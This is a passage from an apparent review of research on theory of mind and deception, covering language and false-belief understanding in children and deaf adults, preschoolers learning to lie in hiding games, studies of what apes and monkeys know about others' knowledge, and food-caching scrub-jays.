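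Three-year-olds have trouble with such sentences even when they don't have to guess what anyone thinks. An experimenter tells them that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she had found, they answer "a mouse".

In 2003 Hale and Tager-Flusberg randomly assigned 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complements to one of three kinds of training. Children who practised complements improved on complements and on a range of theory-of-mind tasks. Children who practised false-belief stories improved on theory of mind but not on complements. A third group practised relative clauses, as in "the girl who is jumping", and did not improve on theory of mind. Because the children were assigned at random, brain maturation cannot explain the difference. The second group's results also show that practising complements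 is not the only way to improve theory of mind.

de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, followed 258 American children aged three to five from poor communities over several months. At the first test, a child's grasp of complements, vocabulary and ability to hold back an impulsive answer all contributed to success on false belief. By the last test, complements made the main direct contribution, and the other two worked largely by way of earlier gains. They conclude that a child also needs enough vocabulary and self-control to profit from the grammar, which would explain why nobody trains a two-year-old to pass.

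There is also evidence against a special role for grammar. De Villiers and de Villiers cite two studies of Cantonese, where hardly anything in the sentence marks a complement, that did not find that children needed complements first. In the closely related Mandarin, however, the correlation is strong, and training on complements with verbs of communication helped. The mouse question sets what someone said against what is true, as a false-belief task does, so a child could fail both for the same reason. When Dutch researchers asked children only to report what different people had said, with the truth unknown, success was unrelated to false-belief understanding. But an English study that also left out the contrast did find a link. The evidence that language in general is a cause is good, but it is weaker for complements in particular.

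### Does language build the ability or only its expression?

Late signers may still know that people make mistakes but have trouble understanding the question. If so, the gap should disappear on tests with hardly any words.

Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, tested deaf children's theory of mind using pictures of thoughts in place of long questions, in studies with 100 and 39 participants. Late signers still did worse than native signers when the researchers took grammar, spatial ability and executive function into account. Other researchers asked no question and recorded eye movements instead. In one such study, ten deaf toddlers of about two with hearing parents did worse than ten hearing toddlers when a character had a false belief, but just as well when its belief was true. That would suggest that conversation shapes the ability well before four, but the groups were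 small and this kind of looking measure has replicated poorly.

Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, tested 12 Estonian children with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, and 18 hearing Swedish children, aged four to eight. Each child took the usual spoken task with dolls, an eye-tracking task, and a new task in which five cards told a wordless story and the child chose the sixth. Hearing children performed above chance on all three. Children with implants did so only on the spoken task, which should have been the hardest if language were merely a barrier. Meristo and colleagues conclude that a spoken story helps these children, perhaps because it draws their attention to what the character saw.

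The figures are less clear-cut than the conclusion. Children with implants scored nearly the same on the spoken task (1.8 out of 3) as on the cards (1.75), and hearing children scored only slightly higher on the cards (1.94). The groups differed clearly only on the eye-tracking measure, at 0.16 against 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study is evidence against the idea that words only hinder these children, but it is too small to show that they rely on words to solve the task.

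On balance, language seems to do more than help children express what they already understand, as both the wordless tests and the training experiment suggest. These tests cannot show whether language gives children the concept of belief or gives them practice in using a concept they already have in some simpler form.

### Adults who never shared a language

The most extreme case is homesigners, deaf people who have acquired neither a spoken nor a signed language and communicate with their families in gestures they invented themselves. Gagne and Coppola studied four in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, who had spent an average of half a year at school. For comparison, they tested six members of the first group of Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling.

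They first tested easier abilities. When a card had a different picture on each side, all four homesigners could tell which one the experimenter saw. When shown a mug or a toy truck on a turntable, they chose the photograph that matched the experimenter's view about as often as the other groups did, though one mostly chose the photograph that matched his own. In the false-photograph test, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid it face down, and replaced the duck with a truck. Every participant knew that the photograph would show the duck. Homesigners can therefore keep an outdated picture of the world in mind without confusing it with the present.

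In the false-belief tests, participants first made the mistake themselves. They chose the plate with the most cookies and found that those cookies were fake. They matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes and found a key inside. Then a newcomer faced the same choices, and participants earned money for predicting what he would do. No homesigner predicted either mistake. Half of the signers and half of the Spanish speakers predicted the cookie mistake, and one of the six signers and three of the eight Spanish speakers predicted the matchbox mistake. Those who failed made the same kind of error, choosing what they now knew to be true.

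The four participants without a language are a very small sample. If four of the 18 participants were picked at random, all four would have failed the cookie test about one time in nine, and the matchbox test about one time in three. Many of those who had a language failed too, which suggests that schooling matters or that the test is hard. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), a conference abstract, describes 35 deaf Peruvians aged 6 to 22. All but one passed the false photograph test, but only seven passed the cookie test and eleven the matchbox test. Older participants with more years of language did better on the cookie test. Language experience made no measurable difference on the matchbox test, which the title does not reflect.

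Begby objects to inferring anything about social ability from such failures. Homesigners work, joke and cooperate with their families and neighbours, and he thinks this evidence should count for more than a laboratory game. Gagne and Coppola agree that their participants show no social impairment. They also suggest that the participants may have expected a hearing newcomer to know about the key, because deaf people constantly find that hearing people know things they themselves had no way of learning. The first Nicaraguan signers are also more capable than their scores suggest. According to *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, they switch between several characters' perspectives as readily as the younger signers when telling a story. Tager-Flusberg noted in 2011 that nobody had tested whether the adults' eye movements showed an understanding that their answers did not.

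These four adults had full-sized brains and decades of social life, but no shared language. They could work out what another person saw, and from which angle, and could remember that a record was out of date. They also lived ordinary lives among other people and invented a system of gestures to do so. But they did not predict that someone else would make the mistake they had made themselves a few minutes earlier, which most five-year-olds can do in a simpler story. Their failure cannot be due to a lack of neurons, but it doesn't show how few neurons would be enough for someone who had grown up in conversation.

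## When do children start to deceive, and what makes them better at it?

A lie succeeds only if someone ends up believing something false. Lying could therefore show whether children can use their understanding of belief, beyond answering a question about Maxi. But a child may also lie just because a certain answer brings a treat. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations with games in which a child wins prizes by sending an adult to the wrong place. In such games, three-year-olds who were honest at first have become regular liars within days.

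### The first lies

Elena Hoicka of the University of Bristol and her colleagues surveyed the parents of more than 750 children under four. About a quarter of the children had deceived someone before they were ten months old, and half had by 17 months, according to Nautilus' *Babies learn the art of deception before their first birthday*. The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* gives examples from older children, such as claiming to have eaten all the peas after eating a quarter of them, or blaming a ghost for missing chocolate.

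These are parents' interpretations, and the earliest cases are the hardest to interpret. A baby who stops reaching for a forbidden object when a parent turns round may have learned only that the parent interferes when watching, in which case the behaviour is functional deception at most.

Psychologists observe lies directly with the temptation-resistance task, in which an adult tells a child not to look at a hidden toy, leaves the child alone with it, and later asks whether the child peeked. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites two such studies, by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2008) and by Angela Evans and Lee (2013), for the findings that children begin to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three, and that better liars do better on theory-of-mind stories.

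Children start lying about a year before half of them can predict where Maxi will look in the false-belief task. A denial takes little skill, since a child may have learned that saying "no" prevents a scolding without considering what the adult will believe.

### Why young liars give themselves away

After a child denies looking, the experimenter asks what the toy might be, and many young children name it. To avoid this, the child has to remember the claim, work out what someone who had not looked would know, and hold back the right answer. The child also has to consider what the adult will conclude about what the child knows, which is a belief about a belief.

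According to *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, understanding false beliefs predicts which preschoolers lie, while understanding beliefs about beliefs predicts which of them avoid giving the lie away. Similarly, a 2021 meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind correlates much more strongly with keeping up a lie than with telling one, according to *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024).

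Children sometimes also have to account for physical evidence when they lie. Evans, Xu and Lee (2011), in *When All Signs Point to You*, asked 247 Chinese children aged three to five not to lift a cup, then left them alone with it. Lifting the cup left traces, so a convincing lie had to fit what the adult would find.

Studies of autistic children show the difference between telling a lie and keeping it up most clearly, because many autistic people have difficulty working out what others think. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 14 of 15 autistic children lied about having looked at a forbidden object, but only one of the 14 then pretended not to know what it was. The groups were very small, and another study found that autistic children were as good as others at giving a plausible answer to the follow-up question. Still, children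 who can deny something convincingly may be unable to keep up the lie.

### The windows task

A child who lies about peeking has broken a rule and may be afraid. A hiding game removes this complication. In the windows task, which James Russell and colleagues published in 1991, the child plays against an opponent for a treat in one of two boxes. Each box has a window that only the child can see through. The child points to a box, and the opponent looks there. If that box is empty, the child wins the treat. Three-year-olds kept pointing to the box with the treat, although they lost it every time.

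One explanation is that the children lacked the necessary theory of mind. A child who does not understand that pointing can make someone believe something false has no reason to point at an empty box. This fits the Maxi results, in which the youngest children also consistently name the real location.

The other explanation is weak inhibition, meaning that the child cannot suppress a strong impulse. Small children point at things they want many times a day, so a three-year-old may know that the opponent should go to the empty box and still be unable to resist pointing at the treat.

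Results from autistic people do not distinguish between these explanations. In two of the three windows studies that Bagnall and colleagues review, autistic participants kept pointing to the full box more than four-year-olds did. But autistic people often have difficulty both understanding others' mental states and controlling their own responses, so either could be the cause. In a different hiding game against a computer, autistic children misled their opponent as accurately as other children but took longer.

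Powell and Carey (2017) describe the experiment that would best test whether weak self-control hides knowledge a child already has. Researchers would take children who normally show the knowledge, temporarily weaken the self-control of a randomly chosen half, and see whether that half did worse. Powell and Carey think psychologists had not tried this because they saw self-control as a stable trait that changes only with long training. The training studies on lying do the opposite, giving children who do not deceive something they may lack.

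Researchers disagree about how much training young children need to deceive. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) left children under four out of a deception experiment because they thought children that young need extensive training before they deceive systematically. In *Small-scale deceit* (1989), Chandler, Fritz and Hala disputed the claim that children under four cannot deceive at all. They had 50 children aged two and a half to five play a hide-and-seek board game, and recorded the deceptive strategies the children came up with themselves.

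### Teaching honest children about beliefs

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether theory of mind can cause lying. To find children who did not yet lie, they had each child pick a favourite sticker, which the child could keep only by winning ten candies. The child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child indicated, so the child could win the candy only by lying. The researchers kept 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth on all ten trials.

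They randomly assigned these children to one of two kinds of training, each with six sessions held every other day. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the theory-of-mind group practised tasks like the one with the crayon box, working out what another person would think a pencil box held. The control group practised reasoning about quantities.

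The children trained on theory of mind improved on theory-of-mind tests, and the control group did not. When both groups played the hiding game again, the trained children lied more, and the difference was still there a month later.

Nobody rewarded the children for pointing at an empty cup during the training, so a learned habit cannot explain the difference between the groups. Both groups also had the same number of sessions with an adult. This is the best evidence that thinking about beliefs can cause children to deceive.

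But the study was small, and it cannot show which part of the training mattered. A pencil box with something else inside is also a trick on the child, so the trained children may partly have learned that tricks are allowed in these sessions. The control children began to lie too. Both groups played the game on six consecutive days after the training. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that both lied more and more, with the trained group staying ahead, so playing the game was evidently a kind of training as well.

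Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing gift. Half read and discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion and double bluffs in four weekly sessions, while the rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks later the first group told more polite lies, but six months later the difference had gone. Children of that age already know how to lie, so the training may have changed their willingness more than their ability. Each group had one teacher, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the teacher.

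### Ten days of playing for treats

Ding, Gail Heyman and colleagues next studied what children would discover without being taught. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children aged about 35 months played a game like the one with the cups in ten sessions of ten trials each. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life* gives the results for the roughly 80 children, from a preschool in eastern China, who finished the study.

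On the first day they deceived the experimenter on only 12% of trials. Pointing at random would have deceived the experimenter half the time, so they were clearly pointing to the right cup on purpose or out of habit. The average rose to 50% on the second day, 64% on the fourth and 84% on the tenth.

The averages conceal three very different groups:

- Fast learners deceived on 35% of trials on the first day and on every trial from the second.
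- Intermediate learners never deceived on the first day, did so on 67% of trials by the fourth, and did so every time by the eighth.
- Slow learners also started at zero and had reached only 41% by the end.

Children who learned to deceive quickly scored higher on theory of mind and on executive function, including inhibition. Heyman concludes in *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* (The Conversation) that competitive games can teach children to deceive once they have the underlying skills.

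The children may have realised that they could make the adult believe something false, or they may have learned the rule "point to the other cup", as the chimpanzees facing the white-coated trainer may have done. A jump to 100% overnight looks more like a realisation than a habit strengthened by each treat. But with only two cups, a child who kept losing could have made the same jump by trying the other one. Every child also played the game, so the study had no control group to show how three-year-olds change over the same days without it.

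A second experiment from 2018 did have a control group. As Medical Xpress (2018) describes it, children of about 40 months played a game on four days in which they hid a treat in one hand and an adult had to choose the hand they indicated. The researchers taught only one group to lie in order to win. That group then did better on standard tests of self-control and theory of mind. If that result is right, learning to deceive teaches children something more general than where to point. But Wang and colleagues note that the children took the tests the day after the training ended, so the gain may be a brief effect of practice in taking another person's perspective.

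### Do children with better theory of mind lie more?

Children with better theory of mind tend to be better at deception, but the relationship is weak, which suggests that deception does not depend mainly on theory of mind. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee and Imuta's meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.23, and another from the same year found 0.17. Theory of mind would then account for about 3 to 5% of the differences between children in how much they lie. Most of the studies tested each child only once, so they could not show which ability came first.

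Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind*, followed 97 Chinese children through three visits, four months apart. At each visit, the children played ten trials of the cup game and took tests of self-control, memory and five parts of theory of mind. Only one part, understanding that people want different things, significantly predicted an increase in lying by the next visit. But 91% of the children already passed that test at the first visit, so the result rests on the roughly nine who failed. Understanding that people can know or not know something predicted later lying only marginally (p = 0.056), as did inhibition (p = 0.063). Understanding false beliefs did not predict it.

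At the first visit, only 10% of the children passed the false-belief question, yet they lied on an average of 4.55 of ten trials. An average that high requires at least 45% of them to have lied at least once, so at least three quarters of the liars had failed the question. The lying scores also varied almost as much as a ten-point scale allows, so most children lied nearly every time or hardly ever. Many had found that lying won the game before they could say where someone with a false belief would look.

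Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about false belief. They followed 104 children for eight months, also with three visits, but these children were about eight months older. False-belief understanding at each of the first two visits predicted lying at the next, even after they controlled for age, language, family background and inhibition. Lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. They asked several false-belief questions at each visit, while Zhao and colleagues asked one, so they may have measured the ability better. However, the children always answered these questions just before the hiding game, which may have prompted some of them to use the same ideas in the game. Inhibition at the first visit had almost no correlation with lying.

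A third study, by Talwar and colleagues (2019), found no link between lying and theory of mind or executive function, either at about age four or two years later. Together, the three studies do not establish which part of theory of mind children need to start lying.

Comparing the two Chinese studies also suggests how much practice matters, because both used nearly the same game.

| Study | Average age at first visit | Lies in 10 trials, first visit | Four months later | Eight months later |
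|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 46 months | 4.55 | 6.21 | 8.43 |
| Wang and colleagues | 54 months | 4.18 | 7.02 | 6.99 |

At their third visit, the children in the study by Zhao and colleagues were 54 months old and lied twice as often as first-time players of the same age. The 20 earlier trials seem to have made more difference than eight months of age, though this is only suggestive because the two samples came from different kindergartens and worked with different experimenters. The ten-day experiment fits this, because its children reached the same 84% rate of lying when they were more than a year and a half younger.

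Older preschoolers lie more even when none of them has played the game before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, had 109 children play for an absent child who would receive the prize stickers. Three-year-olds lied on 1.66 of ten trials, four-year-olds on 4.97 and five-year-olds on 6.70. After controlling for age, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between lying and false-belief understanding. Some of the increase with age may reflect a growing willingness to help. Guo, in *The Motivation Behind Early Deception*, found that children first deceive mainly for their own benefit, and deceive equally for others' benefit only from about four. A three-year-old who tells the truth in this game may therefore be able to lie but not care enough about the absent child's stickers.

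### What practice changes

At this age a child's brain grows by little more than 0.1% of its adult volume in two weeks, so brain growth cannot explain why the same children deceived an adult on 12% of trials on the first day and 84% on the last. Most of them already had a big enough brain to play the game well, and they learned how over a few dozen trials in which they could lose a treat.

The slow learners gained much less from the same opportunities. They started with weaker theory of mind and self-control, which children develop over years through the maturation and conversation discussed earlier. Reward and teaching seem to work quickly on children who already have some of these skills, but nobody has shown that reward and teaching can replace the skills. Weak inhibition probably contributes to the youngest children's failures, but it cannot be a fixed barrier for most children, because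 they overcame it within days.

These games are also poor evidence of strategic deception, because the adult always closes her eyes and always believes the child. A child could win every time by learning that she goes wherever someone points, without thinking about her beliefs. A harder version would let the adult peek on some trials, to see whether children stop lying when she already knows where the treat is. The 2015 training experiment comes closest to showing that children try to change what the adult believes, since practice in thinking about beliefs made them deceive more.

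## Do apes and monkeys know what others know or believe?

Experiments on apes and monkeys, unlike the children's cup games, usually vary what a rival or partner has seen, to test whether the animal takes that into account. After almost fifty years of research, there is fairly firm evidence that at least some apes can track what others see and know. Researchers still disagree about whether apes recognise ignorance or false belief, and apes that track what a rival can see do not reliably use this to mislead it.

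### Food that a dominant has not seen

A low-ranking chimpanzee that goes for food in plain view of a dominant one will usually lose it. In 2000, Hare, Call and Tomasello used this to test whether chimpanzees know what others can see. They put two pieces of food between a subordinate and a dominant, one in the open and one behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, but lost this preference when the barrier was transparent. The 2001 experiment with the shut door, which Povinelli and Vonk criticised, tested whether subordinates also know what a dominant has seen.

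Maria Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli could not reproduce the 2000 result. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reproduced it in 2007 and showed that it depended on the distance between the pieces of food. This makes sense, because a dominant can easily take both pieces if they lie close together.

For a time, chimpanzees seemed to show such understanding only when competing. They could find hidden food by watching a competitor try to reach it, but not when a helpful person pointed to it. Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017), in *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, tested whether cooperation was the difficulty. An ape chose one part of an apparatus, and a partner of its own species then tried to choose the same part. A barrier hid some of the parts from the partner. When both animals won food for matching, the 12 apes chose a part the partner could see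 in 67.7% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a neutral version where the partner could not get food, apes had no preference for visible parts.

The failure with pointing may simply have been a lack of attention. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) found that nine chimpanzees used a person's pointing to find food if the person also called their names and made chimpanzee food calls, but failed without those sounds. Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when the group members nearby do not know about it.

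A behavioural rule can still explain each of these results, but a single rule that explained them all would have to be very general, something like "others act only on what has been in their line of sight". An animal with such a rule can predict others almost as well as one with a concept of seeing. Apes' ability to track what others see and have seen is therefore well established, whatever mechanism produces it.

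### Awareness without ignorance in monkeys

Monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but they also seem to keep track of what others have seen. Laurie Santos and her colleagues study rhesus macaques by measuring how long they look at an event, a method also used with infants. In a 2011 experiment, a woman watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Monkeys looked longer if she then reached into the wrong box, as if this surprised them. But if the fruit moved to the other box while she could not see it, they looked about equally long whichever box she chose. They did not expect her to reach into the original box, although a five-year-old would.

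Alia Martin and Santos proposed in 2016 that a monkey registers when another individual is aware of something the monkey itself knows to be true. They call this an awareness relation. On their account, the monkey expects the other to act on that fact while the relation holds. When the relation breaks, the monkey has no expectation about what the other will do, and does not think of the other as ignorant or mistaken.

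Horschler, Santos and MacLean found evidence in 2019 that monkeys track awareness relations rather than beliefs. While a person's view was blocked, the object left its box and then went back in. She was still right about where it was, but the monkeys no longer expected her to search there. This is hard to explain if they represented her belief, but it makes sense if an unseen movement breaks an awareness relation.

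This account matters for estimating the minimum scale because awareness relations take little to represent. An animal that uses them needs only its own picture of the world and a record of who is aware of which parts. To represent a false belief, it must also store a second picture that conflicts with its own and keep the two separate.

Hayashi and colleagues, however, reported in 2020 that macaques' eyes do anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, and that this depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Differences in social life may not affect macaques' theory of mind much. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared macaques that differ in how strictly they enforce rank. One of its tests was whether a monkey looks up when a person does, which demands much less than predicting where a person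 will search.

### Do bonobos recognise ignorance?

The awareness account could also apply to apes. In the food contests, an ape can do well by avoiding food that its rival knows about, and it doesn't need to recognise when its rival is ignorant. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) therefore studied informing, which depends on recognising ignorance because there is no point in telling someone what they already know.

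Three male bonobos took part, aged 13, 25 and 43. Each sat across a table from a man while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. In training, the man always saw where the food went and turned over the right cup, and the bonobo got the food without having to point. In the test, a barrier stood between the man and the cups during the hiding, and in half of the trials it had a window. The second experimenter then removed the barrier. Whether or not the man had seen the hiding, he waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where the food was.

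Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the man had not seen the hiding (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8), and the bonobos also pointed sooner. When they pointed, they chose the correct cup much more often than expected by chance. Townrow and Krupenye also tested one of the three bonobos, Nyota, with nobody at the table. He pointed less, so he was not just reaching for the food.

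Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the task was not new to the bonobos. Training had taught them that food arrives without pointing when the man watches the hiding, and the trials with a window were almost the same as training. In the trials without a window, the bonobos may have gone back to an old habit of pointing at what they want. Or they may have learned during the test that they usually miss the food if they don't point, since a man guessing among three cups finds it only a third of the time.

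Learning during the test is unlikely, because Townrow and Krupenye found no change over the trials, but learning before it is harder to rule out. Townrow and Krupenye disagree with Tauzin about what training does. Apes that Tauzin had earlier tested without practice did not adjust their pointing to what a person knew, although human infants did in a similar test. Townrow and Krupenye think apes first have to discover that the person will help if he can, while Tauzin thinks this discovery is enough to produce the result.

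Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a different objection. A prisoner in a dungeon would point out the key to a passing stranger without any idea of what the stranger knows, and a bonobo might likewise point whenever it has no expectation about what the man will do. An ape that thinks the man is ignorant should expect him to try each cup with equal probability, while an ape that has no view of his mind expects nothing in particular. Both have a reason to point, so pointing does not show whether an ape thinks the man is ignorant.

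Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agree in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that their experiment alone cannot rule this out. They argue that recognising ignorance fits better with evidence that apes track false beliefs, so their case depends partly on the false-belief experiments. The reply does not address Tauzin's objection.

It is also unclear how well three bonobos represent their species. One was Kanzi, whom Carvajal and Krupenye (2025) describe in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* as one of the last survivors of the ape language studies. He pointed, used symbols and responded to spoken English. Even if the sceptics are wrong, the experiment shows only what a bonobo can do after decades of conversation with people.

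### From failed choices to successful glances

For years apes failed false-belief tests in which they had to work out what someone else believed in order to win food. Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello concluded from a 2008 experiment that chimpanzees know what others know, but not what others believe.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, used anticipatory looking instead, as Southgate had with toddlers. They showed films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick and strikes the haystack where King Kong is hiding. In the test, King Kong leaves the scene while the man is behind a door. Half of the apes saw King Kong switch haystacks before the man went behind the door, and half saw him switch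 afterwards, as in Southgate's two versions. As the man walked back between the haystacks, an eye-tracker recorded which one the ape looked at first. A second film used a stolen stone and two boxes.

| Film | Looked first where the man should wrongly search | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Haystacks, same apes again | 19 | 12 | 9 |
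| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 |

Only the test with boxes gives a clear result on its own. The apes' looks split 20 to 10 in one haystack round and 19 to 12 in the other. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about one time in ten, and as the second more than one time in four. The haystack result becomes significant when Krupenye and colleagues pool the two rounds (p = 0.039). In another version, where King Kong does the searching, 28 of the 41 apes looked at neither place.

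Another weakness of the films, shared with the toddler studies, is that many apes may not have been anticipating anything. In the second haystack demonstration, when the man had no false belief, 18 apes looked first at the correct haystack and 15 at the other. When Krupenye and colleagues left out the seven apes that had not anticipated correctly in the second demonstration of either film, the remaining 22 still preferred the place where the man's false belief should lead him to search.

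Heyes suggested that general processes of attention and memory could produce these looks without the apes thinking about the man. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues rejected this in *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, and a control experiment supported them. But Perner's rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, would still be enough to explain the looks.

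### Helping someone who is mistaken

An ape could use that rule to predict where someone will search, so Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, tested whether apes could work out what someone wanted. Their 34 apes had learned to unlock boxes. A man put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant later moved it to the other and locked both. The man tugged at the lid of the original box, now empty. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the object, and a helpful ape should unlock the other box. If he had watched the move, he must have had some reason for wanting the empty box open.

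Apes unlocked the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the man had not seen the object moved and in 53.1% when he had. They got a grape whichever box they chose and did not improve over their six trials, so they had not learned which box to choose from the rewards. Buttelmann and colleagues think getting a grape either way may also be why apes did better here than on earlier tests, in which the prospect of winning food might have distracted them.

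An ape might have thought only that the man didn't know where his object was and must be looking for it. A second study tested this possibility with 29 of the same apes. In one condition, the man saw the object go into a box before the assistant secretly moved it. In the other, he left while the assistant was still holding it. The apes chose the box with the object in 72.0% of trials in the first condition and 50.1% in the second.

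This is the best evidence that apes do more than distinguish knowing from not knowing, but it has gaps. When the man had seen the move, apes chose at random, though a full understanding of his belief should have sent them to the empty box. Sixteen-month-old infants did the same. The conditions also differed in ways other than the man's belief. The assistant was furtive when she moved the object behind his back, which may have drawn attention to its new place. In the second study, he told the apes "The object is in here" in one condition and "The box is made of wood" in the other, which they could have taken as a sign of whether he cared about the object or the box.

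### A barrier that only the ape has looked through

The goggles test removes these cues, because the ape has only its own experience to judge whether someone can see. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* describes how Kano and colleagues combined this test with the box film. They showed each of 47 apes a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, moving food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes, while the other 24 had a mesh that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. The next day, all the apes watched the same film, in which a man saw King Kong hide an object, then hid behind the barrier while King Kong moved the object and took it away.

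Although no ape had ever watched anyone else use such a barrier, those that had learned it was opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object, as if they thought he had missed the move. Apes that had seen through it showed no preference.

The statistics are less impressive than the design. Only 30 apes gave usable looking times, 13 from the opaque group and 17 from the other, and the difference between the groups was modest (p = 0.033). The groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). First looks had been the main measure in 2016, when total looking time showed no significant effect for the haystacks. Kano and colleagues switched to looking time because it gives more consistent results in studies of people, but the effect appeared in a different measure in each ape study.

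### Hiding and misleading

Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees took up to 120 trials to mislead the selfish trainer reliably. But in a 2006 study by Hare, Call and Tomasello, eight chimpanzees competed with a human for food and, from their first trials, approached it by a route he could not see, sometimes going the long way round.

An ape can hide something from a rival without wanting the rival to believe anything false, so hiding is not yet strategic deception. Still, an ape that can track what others see should be able to hide things from them, so it is surprising that apes don't always manage it. In the competitive version of the experiment by Grueneisen and colleagues, an ape won food only if its partner failed to copy its choice, so it should have chosen a part that the partner could not see. Apes did so in only 44.1% of trials, no better than guessing. Katja Karg and colleagues found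 that chimpanzees would uncover food for a helpful person but would not cover it up in front of a competitor.

Four-year-old children showed the opposite pattern in a similar game, choosing correctly in 70.8% of trials when competing and 52.8% when cooperating. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that apes find it harder to arrange what a rival will see later than to stay out of sight themselves. The apes may also have understood the competitive game less well. No ape in these experiments has been shown to create a false belief on its first attempt, which a test of strategic deception would require.

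### What would settle the ape dispute

It is well established that apes track what others have seen, and monkeys probably do too. Whether they recognise that others are ignorant or hold false beliefs is disputed, and the evidence for false belief in apes is suggestive but thin. The studies are also less independent than they look. Twenty of the 34 apes in the first helping study and most of those in the goggles test took part in the 2016 looking study, and Call was an author of all three papers.

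Royka and Santos propose testing what apes expect an ignorant person to do. An ape that recognises the person's ignorance should expect him to look for information, and should be surprised if he finds food at once in one of fifty hiding places. An ape that has no expectation about him should not be surprised whether he looks for information or finds the food at once. Townrow and Krupenye endorse this test.

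The pointing experiment could also use the barrier from the goggles test. If bonobos pointed more for a man behind a cloth that they knew from their own experience to be opaque, Tauzin could no longer explain the pointing by what they had learned about watching and being fed. Research on false belief needs a larger study across several zoos, like the ManyBabies 2 study of toddlers, with the measure fixed in advance and apes that have not seen the films before. But few apes live where researchers can test them, so even a study of every suitable ape might be too small to detect a modest effect.

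## Do ravens and jays take account of what a rival has seen?

Ravens and jays compete over hidden food in daily life, whereas apes do so when an experimenter arranges it. Both birds belong to the crow family, many of whose members hide surplus food and come back for it later, which biologists call caching. Other birds remember where they saw the food hidden and steal it once the owner has left.

A bird can protect its hidden food by keeping track of what its rivals have seen, since that affects what they can steal. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, note that ravens guard their stores by finishing hiding food more quickly when competitors are present, using obstacles as screens, waiting until competitors have gone, and staying away from finished caches while competitors are about. The sight of another raven could trigger all of these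 as habits, so more demanding experiments test the owner when no rival is in view.

### Only thieves guard against theft

Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published the first such experiment in 2001. They gave western scrub-jays, which newer papers call California scrub-jays, a bowl of wax worms and an ice-cube tray filled with sand to hide them in. In some sessions another jay watched from a neighbouring cage, and in others a towel blocked its view. Three hours later, with no other bird able to see, the jay that had hidden the worms got its tray back, along with a new one, and could eat the worms or hide them again.

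The experiment used three groups of seven jays from an earlier study. In that study, one group had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it, one had stolen food without seeing it hidden, and one had only watched. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that the birds hid again in the tests at Cambridge.

| Earlier experience | After a rival had watched | After hiding food in private |
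|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole | 28% | 8% |
| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched but never stole | 10% | 6% |

Both groups of jays that had stolen food re-hid more of their own after a rival had watched them hide it, mostly in new places, while the jays that had never stolen showed no reliable difference. The jays that had both watched others hide food and stolen food then filled two trays in quick succession, one in front of a rival and one in private. They re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched trays and 4% of those from the private trays, so they were not just reacting to a rival's presence that day.

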